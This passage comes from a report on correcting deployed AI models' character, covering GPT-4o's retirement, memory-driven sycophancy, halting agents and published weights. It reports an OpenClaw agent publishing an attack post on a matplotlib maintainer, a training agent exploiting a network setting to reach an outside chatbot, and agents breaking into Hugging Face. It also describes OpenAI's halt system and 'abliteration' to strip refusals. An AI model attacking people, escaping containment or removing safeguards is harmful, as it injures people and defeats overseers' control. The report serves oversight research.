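| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back to the earlier version reduced mourning by about 12 points (d = 0.44) when the companion had turned cold, but mourning remained far higher than for an unchanged companion. When the companion had not changed, the option increased mourning by about 8 points (d = 0.40). De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden difference.

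Improvements can cause grief too. In another experiment, 302 users imagined one of three updates. Mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed and 21 when the companion became better at understanding them (d = 0.36). It averaged 40 when the companion could talk to thousands more people and be in love with hundreds of them (d = 1.01). All these participants were imagining an update, and people often predict their own feelings badly. But the results suggest that even a repair that improves a model will upset some of the people used to it.

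De Freitas and his colleagues later extended the work to ChatGPT. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that they examined 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after Replika's change and the launch of GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in ChatGPT communities. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The mental health figures are based on word use and don't measure diagnosed conditions, and people who post on Reddit may react more strongly than most.

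The ChatGPT figure also includes complaints that had nothing to do with character. GPT-5 used an automatic system to choose how to handle each request, and that system broke on launch day. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Altman said the failure had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

### Whether the missed trait was the fault

The users' case is easiest to accept when they had built their work around GPT-4o. They had paid for a product, learned its quirks and lost it overnight. One former subscriber had used different models for creative work, logic, research and writing, and lost them all at once.

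People who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support had more to lose. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison relays, agreed that ChatGPT should be more careful with life advice. But she pointed out that losing that advice without warning could hurt someone who already relied on it.

Users also object that the company alone decides what a good companion is. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange argues that the provider is a third party in these relationships and controls what the AI is. A human friend may change, but no company can rewrite him between conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance on the model. It made this a root rule, so users cannot override it, even if they are lonely adults who want such a companion and understand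 what it is.

Daring Fireball, by contrast, argues that many people who missed the old model missed its flattery, which the site finds "transparently phony". It accepts that paying customers deserve notice but thinks it unreasonable to expect old models to stay available forever. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports a researcher's 2026 warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Their attachment would then be a safety problem, because it would protect a faulty model from correction. Some OpenAI staff were also hostile to GPT-4o. Wu records that Roon, the pseudonymous commentator who doubted that prompts could cure ingrained tics, works at OpenAI and wrote "I hope it dies soon" about GPT-4o in November 2025.

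Users' wish to have a model back does not show whether it was good for them, and neither did the ratings in OpenAI's April 2025 test. Someone the model has flattered for months is an even worse judge of flattery than someone giving a single thumbs-up.

But people can miss an old model without missing its faults. Some of the protesters wanted GPT-4o's creativity or its way of writing, and a model can be warm without agreeing with everything. A developer could find out what people miss by showing them pairs of equally warm replies, where one goes along with a bad plan and the other points out the problem. If most preferred the honest reply, the developer could restore the warmth without the excessive agreement.

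### Ways to make the change

The simplest concession is to give users notice of the change. This lets them finish projects, save their conversations and try the replacement, but it also keeps the faulty model in use for longer. Three months' notice would do little harm if the fault were a habit of mentioning goblins, but it would be indefensible if the model were congratulating people on stopping their medication.

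Users can also grow more attached to a model's character the longer a correction is delayed. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update without notice after less than a week, before many people could have become attached to it. By contrast, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days by Wu's count when GPT-5 replaced it. A developer that corrects a fault early will probably cause less grief as well as less harm.

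A developer can also make the change gradually. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that no platform had deliberately designed how a relationship with an AI companion should end. Their proposals include "sunset modes" that wind a companion down slowly, readable copies of old chats, and a review of the psychological effects before major updates, according to the forum summary *[Paper] What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*. A gradual transition requires the developer to run the old and new models side by side, and it may satisfy nobody. When OpenAI kept GPT-4o but sent sensitive messages to other models, it corrected the riskiest replies without changing the rest of the character. Yet 21% of the #keep4o posts with a specific demand objected to this or other interventions in the model's behavior.

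With selectable personalities, all users can move to the repaired weights and still have some choice of style. OpenAI took this approach in the months before it retired GPT-4o. Altman wanted GPT-5 to become warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* (2025). OpenAI added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A week before announcing the retirement, it also changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the default personality more conversational.

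Letting users adjust the model's personality is probably the best choice for a mild fault, but the developer has to test each setting as a separate character. A user who turns the warmth up might get some of the flattery back, so the developer should run its sycophancy tests at the warmest setting as well as the default. Training a model for one personality can also affect the others, as happened with OpenAI's Nerdy option.

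Keeping the old version available to a limited group is the most generous choice but the worst for the repair, because the people most attached to a faulty model are the most likely to keep it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one user in 1,000 is at serious risk from flattery, and that 10% of these people choose the old version, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. Only about 0.11% of all users would be on the old version, but they would include a tenth of those at risk. Replika's cutoff date kept the old behavior from spreading to new users but had the same weakness, because it restored that behavior to the people already attached to it.

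Restoring an old version may not bring back the character people remember. The only fixed snapshots of GPT-4o still available to business customers date from 2024, and the name chatgpt-4o-latest stopped working on February 17, 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how some users have instead tried to recreate their companions on other models by writing instructions for how the new model should behave.

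## When the persona carries memory

A chat service's memory stores text about earlier conversations and later adds it to the model's input. This can automatically carry an old persona over to a new model, which some users do by hand when they write instructions to recreate an old companion. When a version is replaced, as in the rollback of GPT-4o, the notes it wrote can remain and be added to the corrected version's input.

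### Kinds of memory

ChatGPT uses several kinds of memory. OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work* describes saved memories as short notes about things such as the user's job or allergies, which the service keeps until the user deletes them. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, and what it takes from them changes over time. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" picks out the useful information, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Users can add custom instructions, which also go into new chats.

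Some other systems search old transcripts and insert the passages that seem relevant to the new question. Agents such as OpenClaw keep plain text files that the model reads and edits itself.

Users explicitly request very few of the memories a model stores. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from donated ChatGPT histories and found that only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found 4.64% among 7,051 memory updates. The deployed version of a model therefore writes most of the notes that later versions will read.

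### One note and two versions

Suppose a company deploys a version of its chatbot that flatters users, and a user writes, "Call me Captain, and promise you'll always back me up." The chatbot promises, then saves a note to the user's account: "User goes by Captain. Always agree with Captain's decisions."

Two days later the developer rolls the model back but leaves the stored notes alone. The following week the user opens a new chat and asks whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. The service sends the note to the restored model along with her question. Memory, m, therefore joins the system prompt s, the conversation c and the weights w in determining the reply:

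P(next token | s, m, c, w)

The rollback changed the model's weights but not its memory, which still contains a note written by the faulty version. Nothing in the note shows that the faulty version wrote it, so the restored model treats it as the user's standing request.

Suppose the restored model endorses 5% of bad plans, and the note multiplies those odds by eight. The model would then endorse about 30% of this user's bad plans. If 2% of users have a note like hers, the average across the service would rise only from 5% to 5.5%, which the developer could easily miss.

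On May 2, 2025, OpenAI wrote that memory had worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory "broadly increases it". Both can be true if memory's effect is large for a few people. OpenAI did not say how it had looked for a broad effect.

### Sycophancy with and without memory

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, and with a memory profile condensed from those conversations.

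| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with past conversations, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three models, the profile had much more effect than the conversations it summarized. Jain and colleagues think the instruction to personalize that came with the profile may have mattered more than the facts in it. Conversations unrelated to the user also raised Llama's rate by 15 points and Gemini's by 9, so some models become more agreeable with almost any long context.

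The past conversations all came from GPT-4.1 Mini, so the other four models worked from a history that another model had helped write. A corrected successor would be in a similar position. GPT-5.1's result suggests that a model can receive such a history without becoming more sycophantic. But Jain and colleagues could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots and used a simple method of their own.

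Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested commercial memory products, though not the ones inside ChatGPT or Claude. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, stored them in three memory systems, and then asked the model a related question. They measured how often the model switched from an answer it had got right without any context to the user's wrong one. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when given the whole earlier conversation and 41.2% when given notes from the memory system Mem0. On science and medicine, the rates were far lower, 1.1% and 3.5%.

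Bensal and colleagues mostly blame the step that turns a conversation into notes, because it keeps what the user believed and loses the chatbot's correction. When they made the chatbot in the original conversations critical instead of supportive, the rate with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user also admitted the mistake, it fell to 6.9%. So if the chatbot had warned Captain about the restaurant in an earlier chat, the notes might leave out the warning.

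Agents that write their own notes have the same weakness. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 1,600 tasks on 16 models in two agent programs. In one task, a user insists that it is never right to throw belongings away, and the agent records this as a preference. In a new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent writes one telling the client to catalog every item. Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and in 35.6% when it had not.

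The agents chose what to save, so some of that gap could come from claims that were persuasive anyway. But when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the gap was still 28.4 points. The notes also tended to be firmer than what the user had said. In 38.8% of runs the agent recorded the claim as a stable preference, a fact or a procedure, and in 25% it left out that the claim came from the user.

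The newest models in four families did much better than their predecessors, but a saved claim still made a large difference.

| | Claim not saved | Claim saved |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 47.3% | 75.9% |
| Newest models | 16.8% | 40.8% |

The saved claim multiplied the failure rate by 1.6 in the earlier models and by 2.4 in the newest. So after a successful retraining, memory will probably account for a larger share of the remaining sycophancy. Each model in this experiment read only its own notes. A successor that is given its predecessor's notes could do worse, because the earlier models generally saved the claim more often.

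### How behavior changes as memories accumulate

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) built an agent's memory by replaying up to several thousand routine office interactions, and asked the same 40 questions after every 200. They counted an answer as a failure only if it was unsafe with memory and the same model gave a safe one without it. For memory designs that search widely and keep old material, the failure rate rose to between 30% and 50% in two simulated offices. A design that used only recent material stayed mostly between 10% and 20%. The trend remained when the interactions were shuffled, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

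These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions that had already caused trouble in a pilot. Most of the failures were lapses of discretion, such as putting one patient's details into a reply to another. Still, the agent's conduct got worse even though nobody had attacked it or changed its weights.

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's impatience, thrift or appetite for risk, then set them tasks where these traits were irrelevant. The models chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral.

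### Personas that users carry to a new model

Users can also save a persona in their own files. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes Reddit users who believed they had awakened a being in ChatGPT, usually GPT-4o. These personas had similar mystical interests, especially in spirals. Many users saved what Lopez calls "spores", collections of text that define one persona so it can continue elsewhere. They also shared "seeds", shorter prompts meant to bring out such a persona in someone else's chatbot. They often moved a persona to another company's model, in many cases at the chatbot's suggestion.

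Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, and about half produced the expected kind of persona. A commenter on Lopez's post reports that a string of symbols recreated the same persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Reasoning models drifted back to their usual character.

This is weak evidence about how common such transfers are or how faithful the copies are. Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. She found few full transcripts, so she usually could not see how much the user had asked for. She judged the resemblance by eye, and any model that follows instructions can play a mystic when prompted to. The user with the string of symbols was recalling a months-long altered state, which another commenter took for mania.

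It is also unclear how much ChatGPT's own memory contributed. Users attributed the trend to the update of April 10, 2025, which let ChatGPT refer to past chats. But Lopez found that cases surged at the start of April, before that update, and she mainly suspects the GPT-4o update of March 27. If OpenAI went back to that March version at the end of April, the rollback returned users to the model she suspects of starting the trend.

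A developer cannot delete a file on a user's computer, so it can only train the model to respond better when someone pastes the file in. It has more control when users transfer memories through its own import feature. Claude stores imported memories as separate edits and may drop personal details unrelated to work, according to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, so an import might lose Captain's pet name.

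### Switching memory off

The fastest repair is to stop adding stored notes to the model's input. This works whatever the notes contain, and the developer can reverse it, because switching memory off need not delete anything. But unless the developer deletes Captain's note, it will return to the input when memory is switched back on.

Switching memory off doesn't harm privacy, but it makes the model considerably less useful. According to OpenAI figures reported by Windows Report, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Someone who mentioned a nut allergy months ago may now rely on ChatGPT to take it into account, so the developer would have to warn users before switching memory off, or at least when it does so. But a model that follows preferences more reliably may also follow a bad note in its memory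 more reliably.

Users can switch memory off themselves. Anthropic lets them do this for a single chat if they choose it at the start. ChatGPT's temporary chats never create memories, but they can still use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message, according to AI Toolbox's *How to manage ChatGPT memory 2026* (2026). Captain could therefore open a temporary chat to get a fresh opinion and still get the promised agreement.

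### Deleting by date

A developer knows when the faulty version was in service, so it could delete every note from that period, which was about five days for GPT-4o's April update. Recording which version wrote each note would work better than going by date, because people were using other models on the same days.

Deleting the note is not enough if the chat it came from remains, because a process that searches old chats could write the note again. OpenAI tells users who want ChatGPT to forget something to remove it from the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, library files and connected apps. Users may not know what to look for. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of five assistants, found that asking about specific details revealed more than the memory settings showed, with a gap of about 35 percentage points for ChatGPT. The developer is in a much better position to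 remove the material thoroughly.

It would also delete a lot of harmless material. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the memories they studied were based directly on what the user had said. A developer could keep the few notes that users had explicitly requested, but that would also keep Captain's promise, which is one of them.

The change may also be permanent. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* notes that users cannot undo a reset of Claude's memory. A developer could instead set the suspect notes aside and let each user decide which to restore. This would respect consent better, but the developer would keep personal data for longer, and some users will restore the promise.

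### Rewriting the notes

The developer can have the corrected model rewrite the notes from the original chats instead of deleting them. Bensal and colleagues tried something similar when they replaced Mem0's notes with short summaries that recorded what both the user and the chatbot had said. Sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate test of recall rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. The summaries were about as short as ordinary notes, so the improvement did not come from giving the model more text.

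They do not recommend the method for products yet, because it cannot reconcile a new summary with an old one. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that each round of summarizing loses detail, so stored preferences can gradually change in strength. "Likes encouragement" might become "wants constant praise" after a few rounds. Summarizing the original chats each time is safer than summarizing a summary.

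This repair intrudes more on privacy than the others because the developer would have to process old conversations in bulk, including those of people who no longer use the service. Dash and colleagues found personal data in 28% of memories and psychological details, such as a fear of failure, in 52%. The chats behind those memories presumably contain more. Users should be able to compare the old and new notes, since the developer is changing how the notes describe them.

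Asking the model to fix its own notes during a conversation is less reliable. Mao and colleagues tested this with MiniMax-M3 in an agent program called Hermes-Agent. Telling the agent that a saved claim was wrong reduced later reliance on it from 36.3% to 33.6%, and asking it to correct or delete the note reduced it to 30.3%. But after two such requests, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes.

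### Separating facts from instructions about character

Captain's note contains a harmless fact about a name and an instruction that damages the model's character. If the service stored them separately, the developer could remove the instruction and keep the name. *AUGUSTUS* (2025) reproduces a prompt for a memory system divided in this way, with one block for the model's persona and another for details about the user. The model can edit both blocks, so a faulty version could still write its promise into the persona block, but after a correction the developer could clear that block and leave the rest.

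It is hard to decide what counts as an instruction. "Captain values loyalty more than criticism" is a fact about the user, but a helpful model may treat it as a request for agreement. The memories that Dabas and colleagues used were descriptions like this one, and they still changed the models' behavior. Filtering out irrelevant memories did not fully solve the problem.

A developer can also label every note as unverified. In Mao and colleagues' test, this reduced reliance on the claim to 27.8%, a larger drop than editing the notes produced. In Bensal and colleagues' experiment, a similar warning lowered GPT-5.2's sycophancy on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Recall also fell by one point, perhaps because the model relied less on useful notes too.

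This approach barely reduces privacy or usefulness, but it raises the hardest question about consent. OpenAI's rulebook lets an explicit instruction override the model's default objectivity. Captain asked for agreement, so the developer would be overruling her. If the faulty version had inferred the wish from her mood, there would be no instruction to respect. A memory system should record whether the user asked for a note, in what words, and which version wrote it, because the developer cannot otherwise tell the two cases apart.

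### Testing new versions on old memories

Developers usually have good reason to test a model on empty accounts, because the results are easier to compare. But Captain's account contains old notes, so to find out how she will fare, the developer has to run both the old and new weights with and without those notes, just as it would run them with old and new prompts to trace a fault.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method suits this well. The developer freezes a copy of the memory, asks a fixed set of questions, and does not save the answers, so that one question cannot affect the next. *DriftGuard* (2026) similarly uses paired runs to estimate how a memory affects an agent's next action and the final result. A developer could use such paired runs to find the notes that cause the most trouble.

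The new version should not ignore every note. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory as the situation requires. A good successor would keep calling the user Captain but tell her frankly what it thinks of the restaurant.

Real notes make the most realistic test but are very private. In Dash and colleagues' sample, 54% of participants had memories containing the kinds of data that European law protects most strictly, such as information about health. A developer could ask for volunteers, as those researchers did, or avoid using anyone's data by running the faulty version, which it should still have, through invented conversations and collecting the resulting notes. Invented users will be less strange than real ones, so this would miss some of the worst notes, but it takes little enough work to do before every non-emergency rollback.

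## When the persona acts as an agent

A chatbot that always agrees with Captain may persuade her to put her savings into the restaurant, but she still has to send the money herself. An agent with access to her bank account could send it for her. Rolling back the model the next day would not recover the money.

An agent is a model running in a loop. A program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or an email account. The model replies with an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model chooses the next action. The loop can run for hours. The person or company that sets up the agent, called the operator, chooses the tools, writes much of the prompt and often runs the program on its own machines.

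Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to answer its suppliers' emails, and the model behind it is too eager to please. In a chat, that fault would produce some unearned praise. Here the agent accepts price rises that a human buyer would refuse, and it works through the night with no one reading its emails. Each rise it accepts becomes part of the text it reads before answering the next supplier. It also passes the new prices to a second agent, which updates the wholesaler's catalog.

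### Correcting a running job

The developer can restore an earlier version of the model, but this can improve only the emails the agent has not yet written. A full correction has five steps, and each depends partly on the operator.

| Step | What the developer can do | What depends on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Refuse the agent's next request to the model | Ending programs and scheduled tasks that the agent has started |
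| Save the state | Keep the requests it received, where its privacy terms allow | Copying the agent's files, notes and logs |
| Replace | Switch the weights or its own instructions | Changing a locked snapshot, the operator's prompt or a character file |
| Inspect | Read the text that passed through its model | Checking what happened in the email account and the catalog |
| Resume or undo | Accept requests again | Restarting the job and reversing its actions |

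Once the developer blocks its requests, the program can no longer use the model. But emails already in the queue still go out, and a scheduled task may try again in an hour. The wholesaler should copy the agent's files before anyone restarts it, because agents often rewrite their own notes and could erase the record of what went wrong.

Replacing the model is easy if the operator uses a name that points to the current version, since the developer can change the underlying weights between actions. But the new version will read a transcript in which it seems to have already accepted a dozen price rises. The tests on Claude and Gemma suggested that even a retrained model has trouble changing course after such a start. The wholesaler would do better to give the new version a fresh description of the task and a checked list of facts, though it would lose some of the agent's work.

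The wholesaler then has to review what the agent did, and can restore the catalog in minutes. An accepted price rise may be a binding agreement, which the wholesaler can cancel only if the supplier agrees. If the agent revealed the wholesaler's budget in an email, nobody can undo that.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows how slow the last step can be. After a security incident that summer, the company paused its most capable models in research jobs that could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could safely resume. Some jobs needed changes first, and a significant number were still paused when OpenAI published its account on August 18. The company reported "great cost and delays" even though it was its own operator and had access to every machine involved.

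### OpenAI's halt system and the September pause

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and when the job next requests model output, the servers check its permission and refuse. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay, which arises because the servers keep recent permissions in a temporary store. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse requests from all the jobs it covers until it is working again.

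Deciding to stop a job can take much longer than stopping it. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that on September 20, 2026, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 900 actions in that time, compared with three or four in the 35 seconds that the article's title gives as the limit for stopping.

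OpenAI's August rule had been stricter, at least for alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert was false. The company has not said whether the September alert was one of these. It now pauses a research job automatically if a model reaches the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

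OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. During the pause, it said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", the Associated Press reported. By the time training resumed, OpenAI had added blocks in two independent layers of its network defenses.

OpenAI described the halt system, the pause and its reviews on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Most of these measures apply to its own systems.

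| Measure | OpenAI's internal systems | Customers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Halt within 35 seconds | All research jobs that use its most capable models | Not covered |
| September pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not covered |
| Review between stages | Before staff use a model outside the research environment | Before public release, but not while a customer's job is running |
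| Monitoring | All use of tools | Most uses |

OpenAI says its services to customers are designed to be more centralized and already have procedures for withdrawing a model and handling emergencies. 凤凰网 reports no time limit for these procedures. OpenAI could therefore probably stop a faulty model for everyone, but the 35-second figure does not show how quickly it could stop one customer's agent.

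After release, the company also investigates past activity. 日本時事新聞 reports that agents and human reviewers look for misuse and for misbehavior by the model, and can combine evidence from several accounts. These investigations could reveal that many wholesalers' agents were accepting bad prices, but only after they had done so.

### Character files that operators control

The person running an agent can also remove a correction. OpenAI's published command for lifting the goblin ban in Codex copies the instructions for GPT-5.5 from a file on the user's machine, deletes every line that contains the word "goblins", and starts Codex with the remaining instructions. OpenAI presented this as a bit of fun, which is reasonable for a ban on goblins, but a user could delete any other line by changing one word in the command. A developer that needs a correction to stay in place should put it in the system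 message, which OpenAI's server writes, or in the weights.

Some agent programs store the agent's whole character in an editable file. OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers, uses a text file called SOUL.md. In the default version, the agent is invited to update the file as it learns who it is, and asked to tell the user when it does.

An operator can correct an OpenClaw agent's character in a minute, without asking the company that trained the model. But the agent may later rewrite the correction. The operator can prevent this by making the file that contains it read-only, and can keep dated copies so that anyone investigating a fault can see when each line appeared.

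OpenAI also runs persistent agents. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* describes placing some controls in trusted services and automatically reviewing the agent's actions. An agent that edited its character file would still be subject to those controls.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice, according to Willison (2026), who linked to Shambaugh's account.

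Shambaugh investigated the attack in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator came forward anonymously and said the agent was a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. It ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts and used scheduled reminders to find projects, submit code and answer comments. The operator usually sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

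The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down if it was right, to call things out, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since it contained no jailbreak or instruction to do harm.

The agent may not have acted alone. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that it did, a 20% chance that an operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The Shamblog shows that the agent published the post 8 hours into 59 hours of activity that continued day and night, which would be hard for a person to keep up. But the operator is anonymous and the agent's full logs are not public, so outsiders cannot check the operator's account or the file.

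The operator had by far the most power to correct the agent, whichever explanation is right. They could have stopped the program, rewritten SOUL.md, switched models, taken away the agent's accounts or deleted the post. The operator said that their only response to the agent's reports of criticism was "you should act more professional". That was a weak correction, because OpenClaw's agents start each session afresh and rely on their files to remember anything. Unless the agent saved the advice, it would have lost it by the next session and still had a file telling it not to stand down.

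The agent later apologized, but the original post stayed up. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the agent's GitHub account then became inactive.

The companies that supplied the models could do less. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no company saw everything the agent was doing, and nobody has identified the model behind the attack, according to the AI Incident Database's *SOUL.md* page. A provider that recognized the agent could have refused its requests, but the operator could have moved to another provider. A developer could also train future models not to attack private individuals, even when a character file asks for a combative personality, though this would do more for maintainers targeted later than for Shambaugh.

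GitHub could have suspended the account once it knew of the attack. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account because he wanted to preserve the public record. He could reject the code and answer in public, but he had no way to change the agent or find its operator. He has called for rules that would make agents traceable.

In a comment, the agent asked what an operator could do to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". This operator could have done much more, including turning the agent off.

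404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another agent that published angry posts after being refused, this time by Wikipedia's volunteer editors. Two cases are too few to show how common such behavior is, but Rathbun's file was evidently not the only setup that could lead to it.

### Copies that influence one another

Agents also read what other agents write. One may summarize a document for a second, which writes code for a third to check. These groups can be large; OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A faulty character can spread through the text agents exchange, even between copies of a model that has since been corrected. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that many copies can coordinate even when their developer means to keep them apart.

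It is less clear how often agents change one another's character. Rathbun's operator said that the agent spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and Shambaugh thinks it may have picked up some of its attitude there. But 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that much of the activity on Moltbook was clearly human, and a study that Shambaugh cites put the share at 54%. Any bad habits an agent picked up there may therefore have come from people pretending to be agents.

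A correction can stop a habit from spreading between agents without making the model immune to it. As in an epidemic, the habit dies out if each faulty agent passes it to fewer than one other on average. Suppose other agents read a faulty agent's messages 200 times, and each reading has a 1% chance of passing on the habit. Each faulty agent then produces two more on average, and the habit spreads. If retraining lowers the chance to 0.4%, the average falls to 0.8 and the habit dies out. The operator can also reduce the number of readings by deleting old messages.

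When agents share a file, it is safer to stop the whole group, clear or label the shared text, and then restart. If an operator restarts corrected agents one at a time while faulty ones are still writing to the file, the corrected agents will read the faulty agents' new messages along with the old ones.

### How much control hosting leaves

A developer that hosts the model has strong control over agents that run on it, because an agent cannot choose its next action without a reply from the developer's servers. The developer can withhold that reply or send one from a corrected model, without the operator installing anything. The developer can also compare thousands of agents and notice a fault that looks like bad luck to each operator. Control Room shows that a company can build a fast way to stop its own agents, and the same principle would work for customers' agents.

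This control is harder to use on agents that customers depend on. OpenAI accepted weeks of delay to its own research, but halting customers' agents would interrupt other people's businesses. Suppose a monitor watches a million customer jobs and wrongly flags one in a thousand. Under a rule like OpenAI's 30-minute one, staff would have to clear 1,000 false alarms in that time or stop harmless jobs. Refusing all requests when the halt system fails would be even harder to justify, since one technical fault could stop every customer at once. A developer might reasonably choose a slower system for customers, but a faulty agent would then have longer to act.

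Delegation also weakens control because people use agents to avoid supervising the work. The operator may be asleep or uninterested when the developer needs help. Rathbun's operator had asked the agent to respond without checking back. Even an attentive wholesaler might need days to find every price its agent had accepted overnight.

On balance, a developer that hosts an agent's model can readily stop the agent and change the model, but is much less able to find out what the agent did or reverse it. Operators of agents with access to money or public accounts should therefore have to name someone who can be reached at any hour and keep logs that the agent cannot edit. They should also set the program to stop when a provider refuses a request on safety grounds. If the program automatically switched to another provider or a downloaded copy of the weights, the developer's halt would only briefly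 delay the agent.

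## When the weights have been published

A downloaded copy of a model keeps working whatever its developer decides. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o in about a day because it controlled the servers the model ran on. If OpenAI had published the flattering version's weights, it could have released a better version just as fast. But everyone with a copy of the old version would have had to hear about the new one, choose to switch and download it.

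*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that rollback with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A developer can make such a model harder to find by no longer offering it, but has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

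### How copies spread and change

Published weights are ordinary files. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up 60.8 GiB, and those of the smaller gpt-oss-20b take up 12.8 GiB and run on a computer with 16 GB of memory. OpenAI lists several common programs for running the models on a user's own machine. Once downloaded, the model doesn't need the internet, so the developer receives no requests that it could refuse or send to a corrected version. The developer also has no conversations to sample, so it loses the production statistics and classifiers that help it notice faults.

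The people who hold copies also change them, most often by compression, which rounds each weight so that it takes up fewer bits. The largest version of WizardLM-2, a Microsoft model from 2024, has 141 billion weights, normally stored at 16 bits each. A hobbyist who prepares models for two consumer graphics cards with a combined 48 GB of memory posted a compressed copy on Hugging Face. To fit in that memory, the weights can average at most 2.7 bits each (48 × 8 / 141). Rounding this coarse can change how a model behaves, and Microsoft never tested the compressed copy. Casper and colleagues list compression among the changes that can weaken a model's safety training.

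Others train the model further on their own data, or merge it with related models by averaging their weights. They can also remove a trait directly. "Abliteration" takes away a model's ability to refuse requests. The person first finds the direction in the model's activations that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers, much as Lu and colleagues found their assistant axis. If r is that direction, scaled to length one, and W is a block of weights that writes into the activations, the edit is:

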